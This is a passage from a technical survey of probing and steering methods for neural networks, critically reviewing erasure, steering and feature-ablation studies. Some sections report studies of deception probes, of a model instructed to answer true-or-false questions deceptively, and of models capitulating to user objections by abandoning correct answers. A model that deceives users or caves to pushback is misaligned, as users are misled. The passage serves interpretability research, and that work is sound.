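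A probe can therefore detect horses fairly well without training on any pictures of horses. But the second probe was trained on the first probe's false positives, so it partly learned to reproduce the first probe's outputs, and some of those pictures may show animals that look like horses. The result doesn't mean that ordinary probes get most of their accuracy from irrelevant backgrounds.

Changing the background is a more direct test. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random images that didn't contain the object. Ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where chance is 50%. Probes trained with hand-drawn masks to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. The best score on the altered pictures was 61%, from outline-trained probes that gave each feature the same weight at every position in the image. Since even these probes did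 badly, some of the drop may come from ResNet-50 itself, which may not process pasted backgrounds well.

They also measured where in the image a probe's score comes from. The score is a sum over positions, so one can calculate the share of positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline. This share was 16% for ordinary probes and 23% for outline-trained ones. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because some objects are small and each position in a late layer draws on a wide area of the image.

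A third measure tested whether flipping the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background changes the score. It is 1 minus the average of |v·Δ|/‖Δ‖, where Δ is the resulting change in the activation and v is the concept vector, scaled to length one. Most probes scored above 0.95, but a random vector would score about 0.997 because the activations in this layer have about 100,000 numbers. A vector that responds to nothing can therefore score high, so the measure is useful only for probes that also detect the object.

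More training data improved most probes, but not the difference of class means. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one without grass barely changes the average, so the mean difference still reflects grass as well as horses. Logistic regression can adjust its boundary to fit that one picture.

### Why these failures don't make probes useless

None of these studies shows that probes are useless, and some include this caveat. Klein claims only that AUROC is a poor guide to whether a score responds to a particular nuisance. Noël's claim is about a way of scoring models, and it leaves open whether the models represent that they are being evaluated.

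Several of the failures can be fixed. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes for deceptive text on Gemma 3 models. The probes had an AUROC above 0.998 on ordinary test data but did much worse when the style of the text changed, falling to chance on the 27B model. Training on texts in several styles raised the AUROC on new styles to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The activations therefore contained a usable signal that the original probes had missed because their training data was too narrow.

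Some probes pass strict tests. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used pairs of sentences with the same morally loaded verb, so only the context determined whether the act was good or bad. The probe detected the difference and scored 0.85 on sentence constructions it hadn't seen in training. Recognising the verb can't explain this result, although particular words in the context might.

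Another option is to reverse the prediction. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predicted the activations of text and speech models from features such as syntax, vocabulary and the speaker's identity. Using several features together lets researchers compare their contributions even when they are correlated. They found that syntax and vocabulary each contributed independently. The method still needs labels for every feature it compares, so it can't account for a nuisance that nobody has thought of. The same limit applies to balanced data, erasure and edits.

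How much a nuisance matters also depends on what the probe is for. In the example at the start of this section, T + 0.6N was the better score for sorting reviews in which service and food usually agree. It would be a poor score for measuring what an edit had damaged, comparing models or explaining their behaviour, because the score then has to measure the concept itself.

### An order for the tests

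It makes sense to start with the tests that need only labels, because edited texts are expensive to write and check.

1. List the attributes that might accompany the concept, such as topic, length, layout, source and gender. Label them and count the examples in each combination. If an attribute always coincides with the concept, collect more data before going further.
2. Fit a bag-of-words classifier and a length-only classifier to the same data. If either comes close to the probe, build a harder test set in which positive and negative examples share vocabulary and format.
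3. For each attribute, measure leakage and conflict AUROC on development data. Use the conflict AUROC to choose the layer and settings, and check how much ordinary AUROC this costs.
4. If the probe is still sensitive, balance the training data or erase the nuisance before fitting, then repeat the third step.
5. Edit held-out texts in three ways, changing only the nuisance, only the concept, or only neutral wording. Read a sample of the edits. Report the average change and the average absolute change, both as a share of the gap between classes.
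6. Test the probe on a source and a style that were absent from training.
7. If the direction comes from contrasting prompts, repeat the whole measurement with about ten wordings. Report every score, next to the scores of sign-flipped directions from the same prompts.

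## Testing whether the model uses the direction the probe found

A probe can track the right concept and still rely on activation values that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose two coordinates of an activation both rise when a review is favourable, but the later layers use only the first. A probe on the second coordinate could be almost perfectly accurate, yet changing that coordinate would leave the output unchanged. Fitting the probe doesn't involve the later layers, so its accuracy can't show whether they use the coordinate.

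A concept can also stay decodable in layers after the network has stopped using it, because the information can remain in the residual stream. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes such a case in Chameleon-7B, a model that processes text and images. Probes for a vision–language distinction performed at ceiling at every layer, but changing the activations along the corresponding direction had the largest effect at layer 5.

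To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. They can remove the concept or add more of it.

### Removing the concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT uses grammatical properties when it predicts words. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and check that it beats guessing the most common class.
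2. Remove the property from the activations by repeated projection (INLP).
3. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure how often it still predicts the right word.
4. Repeat the third step after removing the same number of random directions.
5. Give the correct labels back as extra inputs, fine-tune the word-prediction layer, and check whether accuracy recovers.

The table shows the results for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. Before any edit, BERT got about 94% of the words right.

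| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
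| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily find phrase boundaries, but removing them did not harm BERT's performance. This is good evidence that a model may not need a property that a probe can decode, though only for this layer and this task. BERT may have used the boundaries in an earlier layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

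They also concluded that probe accuracy is unrelated to a property's importance, since the rank correlation between the two was below 0.1 in absolute value. With only six properties, however, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The number of directions removed also varied from 22 to 738, out of 768 dimensions, which affects the damage regardless of the property. We therefore can't rule out a fairly strong link from this table.

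For dependencies, INLP removed nearly everything in the activation, and removing random directions did almost as much harm. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with more precise erasure methods. Each cell gives the share of words the model predicted correctly after the property was removed, then the share after the same number of random directions was removed.

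| Eraser | Dependency | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In this repetition, removing random directions did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. The more precise erasers did give evidence, but removing dependencies with them caused a loss of only 7 to 15 points, compared with the 87 that Elazar and colleagues had measured. Most of the original loss probably came from INLP removing other information along with the dependencies.

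Removing 41 random directions from 768 barely changes anything, so mean projection and LEACE also had an easy control to beat. Giving the labels back is a more informative check. After dependencies were erased, this raised accuracy to almost 97% with either of these precise erasers, but only to 87% with INLP. Recovered accuracy doesn't prove that the eraser removed nothing else, because the fine-tuned layer can learn to use the labels in ways the original model never did. When Elazar and colleagues added labels without erasing anything, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the unedited model's.

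### What a removal can miss

If removing the directions lowers performance more than a well-matched control does, the model depended on something in those directions. It may have depended on a correlated property that was removed along with the concept. The edited activations may also be unlike any that the later layers received in training, and errors on such activations are weak evidence about how the model normally works.

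If performance doesn't fall, the model may have got the same information another way. A linear eraser leaves nonlinear traces, and other tokens may carry copies of the concept. Later parts of the network can also compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how, after researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another increased its effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect, noisy compensation for individual attention heads in several models. If later layers make up for 70% of a loss, removing 10 units of evidence will look like removing 3.

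In the BERT experiment on the last layer, the model could not compensate for the edit because only the word-prediction step came after it. For earlier layers, researchers can remove the direction at every layer, which stops later ones from restoring it. They can remove a component by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, and this choice can change which components seem important, according to earlier work reviewed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026).

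### Adding the concept

The opposite test, steering, pushes the activations toward the concept while the model is running. Sadeghi and Becker replace h with

h′ = h + a‖h‖w,

where w has length one and a sets the size of the push relative to the activation's own length. A researcher tries several strengths, ideally in both directions, and measures how the output changes.

If the output moves toward the concept, the later layers respond to changes along w. They may still make little use of w in ordinary text, where activations might hardly vary in that direction. A large change along w can also take an activation far outside its usual range. In the earlier example with the Fisher direction, the negative and positive classes had mean scores of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1.41. Adding 10 to a typical negative score would put it almost six standard deviations above the positive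 mean, higher than any real text is likely to score.

Activation patching, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as a complement to amnesic probing, reduces this problem. It replaces the original activation with one from a different input. The model really does compute the inserted values, although their combination with the rest of the network's state may still be unusual.

### The best probe is usually a poor direction to push

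Many researchers steer a model with the same direction they use to probe it. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this makes sense, using a family of directions from a covariance-adjusted probe to the difference of class means. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering along each direction raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds of positive words over negative ones after "Overall, the experience was".

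Any direction can seem to have a large effect if the push is strong enough, so a fair comparison needs equal side effects. Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without the push, over 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. It is zero if the predictions don't change. They compared all directions at the same side effect, which was the one the mean difference produced at a fixed, small strength.

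In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. Repeating the experiment at ten depths gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer the model toward true answers at all. In 55 of the 59, the best ranges for probing and steering didn't overlap. The 60 results come from only three models and two concepts, so they are far from independent.

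The covariance within each class explains this. Take the earlier example of two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, where only the first differs between the classes. The Fisher discriminant is w = (1, −0.8), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. But pushing an activation along w also lowers the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference between the classes lies along (1, 0), and the cosine between the two directions is 0.78, so a push of length 1 along w moves the activation only 0.78 toward the other class.

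Multiplying w by the within-class covariance matrix recovers the right direction:

(1 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0).

The same holds in general for the Fisher discriminant. Across real inputs, as the probe score rises, the activations shift on average along the mean difference, even though the probe's weights point in a different direction.

In the real models, the cosine between the best-probe end of the family and the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46. Holding the side effect fixed allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which was not enough to make up for the low cosine. If only movement along the mean difference mattered, a direction near the best probe should have changed the truthfulness margin 33% to 38% as much as the mean difference did. The measured figures were 21% for LLaMA, 25% for Qwen and 64% for Gemma.

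The gap depends on the concept and the texts. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. These results came mostly from fitting the directions on full reviews but steering on shorter prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, a direction near the best probe had 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect, and the intermediate direction kept a clear advantage only in Qwen.

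### What a failed steering test means

A model may still use a concept even if shifting its activations along an accurate probe's weights has no effect. The first alternative to try is shifting them along the difference between the two classes' mean activations, at a strength that produces the same side effect. For truthfulness in LLaMA, this change alone would make the intended effect almost five times as large.

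A push may also have little effect because it is applied at the wrong layer. Probes for truthfulness in LLaMA did about equally well at layers 10 and 28, with AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.937. But a push along the mean difference multiplied the ratio of the true answer's probability to the best false answer's by about 1.6 at layer 10 and by only 1.01 at layer 28. This comparison is rough because each layer had its own limit on the side effect. The effect also depends on the prompt, and in Gemma it fell by two-thirds when Sadeghi and Becker dropped an instruction from the truthfulness prompt.

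Some directions summarize their examples poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the activation differences from individual training pairs point in similar directions, and when the classes are well separated along the mean difference. Researchers can check both before steering. If the pairs' differences point in dissimilar directions, a failed steering test is probably better evidence that the direction is a poor summary than that the model doesn't use the concept.

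### Features that affect only the probe's score

Another approach is to trace which parts of a model produce the probe's score and which produce the model's output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B. They used transcoders, networks that approximate part of each layer's computation with features, most of which are inactive at any time. For each prompt, they traced the features that contributed to the probe's score and those that contributed to the model's next token. They then disabled features that appeared in only one trace, or in both.

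The table gives the probe's average score, followed by the share of prompts for which the next token changed.

| Concept | Score before | Probe-only features disabled | Output-only features disabled | Shared features disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3, 0% | 101.8, 100% | 36.5, 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1, 0% | 28.7, 100% | 0.6, 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4, 0% | −20.9, 92% | −11.2, 17% |
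| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8, 25% | 41.8, 100% | 2.9, 67% |

Disabling the probe-only features cut the toxicity score by 60% and made the sentiment score negative, without changing any next tokens. A probe's score can therefore fall sharply while the model's immediate behaviour stays the same. For truthfulness, however, a quarter of the next tokens changed.

The experiment by Palit and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that internal belief and output generation are separable computations. They had excluded from the probe-only set every feature that the trace linked to the next token, so a small effect on that token was to be expected. The relevant test of whether the model uses the concept is disabling the shared features, which lowered the toxicity score by 66 points and changed 38% of the tokens. The experiment also covers only one token per prompt, and a representation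 of toxicity could matter later in a reply, for instance by affecting whether the model refuses.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for probe alignment and 1% for random features. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout.

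Ranking the features on half the data and testing them on the other half narrowed the gap, with 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The probe-only features still had over eight times the effect of random features. Nearly all the changes went in the same direction. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed from "False" to "True", while accuracy didn't improve. The shared features clearly influence the answer, but part of that influence may be a general bias toward answering "True".

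### Selective units in image networks

In an earlier study, *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) found a similar mismatch in image classifiers. They sorted the units in each layer of four networks into 16 equal groups by how selective they were for a class, such as junco birds, and how active they were on average. They fitted a linear probe to each group, then set the group's units to zero and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

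The most selective groups of units gave the most accurate probes, even when those units responded less to the class than to other classes. But disabling selective units greatly impaired classification only if they were also very active. In one layer of AlexNet, disabling the most selective and active group lowered the correct class's rank for bookcase images by almost 300 places out of 1,000, while disabling neighbouring groups typically had far smaller effects.

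Part of the reason is that setting a unit to zero changes little if the unit was already near zero. The same applies to features in language models. A feature's contribution to a probe's score is proportional to its alignment with the probe times its activation, so a well-aligned feature that is rarely active contributes little. Tiwari and colleagues found that the 16 features best aligned with the probe changed 6.1% of answers, while 16 chosen by taking their activations into account changed 17.6%.

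When removing the components a probe ranks highest has no effect, the edit may therefore have been too small to matter. An effect can also be misleading, because disabling very active units disturbs the network more, whatever they represent. In one of the four networks, very active units were important even when they weren't selective. Comparisons between groups should match the size of the disturbance as well as the number of units.

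### Does a more accurate probe have a larger effect?

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, propose that a direction must be accurate enough before it affects behaviour. They asked language models trivia questions and objected to the correct answers, for example by saying "That doesn't sound right to me." For each model, they computed the direction as the mean difference between activations just before it switched to a wrong answer and just before it kept the correct one. They decided in advance to count a direction as usable if its AUROC reached 0.70. Then they removed the direction at every layer in three models.

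| Model | AUROC | Switches before removal | Change after removal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the most accurate direction had a significant effect, reducing switches by about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil take this as evidence that the margin over 0.70 predicts whether a direction has an effect. They are right that a probe's statistical significance alone is a poor predictor, because the direction in the smaller Qwen model beat its shuffled-label control but had no detectable effect.

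Three directions can't establish the general claim. If accuracy and effect were unrelated, the most accurate of three directions would still have the largest effect a third of the time. In the point estimates, the least accurate direction reduced switching more than the middle one did. The interval for the smaller Qwen model includes −4.8, so its direction could have as large an effect as the larger model's. The difference between the two Qwen effects is 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 5. Only the difference between Llama and the larger Qwen model is statistically significant, and those models differ in much more than AUROC.

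Aamir and Bin Adil also acknowledge that their AUROCs come from 61 to 84 questions and have no confidence intervals. They note that in every comparison, the switch and the refusal to switch followed different kinds of objection, such as an emotional appeal and a plain denial, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of objection. They predict that removing the direction would have no effect in a fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, which had an AUROC of 0.720, but they postponed that test to save money.

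Sadeghi and Becker's results are also evidence against a fixed threshold. In Gemma, the mean-difference direction for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.60, yet steering along it multiplied the true answer's relative probability by about 1.75. Although this experiment tested steering rather than removal, it shows that a direction can classify poorly and still strongly affect behaviour.

### Designing a fair test

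A causal test needs a control in the same model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that removing the direction for a moral concept mostly harmed text about that concept, and that adding it produced more such text. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out a generic effect of intervening on any stable direction, because it didn't use random directions for comparison. The study of capitulation has a similar gap because its negative control was a direction in a different model.

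The control should disturb the model as much as the real direction does. A random direction of the same length may hardly affect the output, so *SteerCheck* and *How Far Can You Steer?* match controls by how much they change predictions on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker did this when they steered models toward saying "I don't know". When the side effects were matched, the real direction raised abstentions on questions where the model had been wrong and uncertain by 44, 30 and 18 points in the three models, while a random direction raised them by 7, 9 and 1. Some of the effect therefore came from disturbing answers that were already unstable, but most of it was specific to the direction. Controls matched on neutral sentences may still disturb the task unequally, so it helps to measure the side effect on task-like text too.

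Choosing the layer and steering strength requires different data from the final test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj used one set of examples to build directions for seven behaviours in four models, and a second set to choose the layer. He then picked the strength with the largest effect that kept the accuracy loss on three general benchmarks within a limit, and made no changes after that. On new data, the changes in behaviour closely matched the earlier ones (rank correlation 0.945). But only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both the behaviour and accuracy tests with a 1-point limit, compared with 72.7% with a 3-point limit.

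Some of the failures at the 1-point limit may be noise. If a push changed 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse, the lower end of the confidence interval would be about −1 point even though overall accuracy was unchanged. Testing against a strict limit on side effects therefore requires a large benchmark.

Finally, the measure of behaviour must be independent of the probe. Adding a·w to an activation raises the score of a probe with weights w by a‖w‖², whether or not the model uses the direction, and is likely to raise the score of a second probe trained on the same labels. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing probe-only features shifted the probe's score almost five times as much as removing shared ones, but changed fewer answers. The model's own choices or word probabilities are better measures. If a language model grades free-form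 replies, researchers should check its errors separately on edited and unedited replies. Aamir and Bin Adil's judge agreed with a human on 81% of 200 replies from models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Its error rate on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models is unknown, and if that rate differed by a few points between edited and unedited replies, the difference could produce or hide an effect of 4.8 points.
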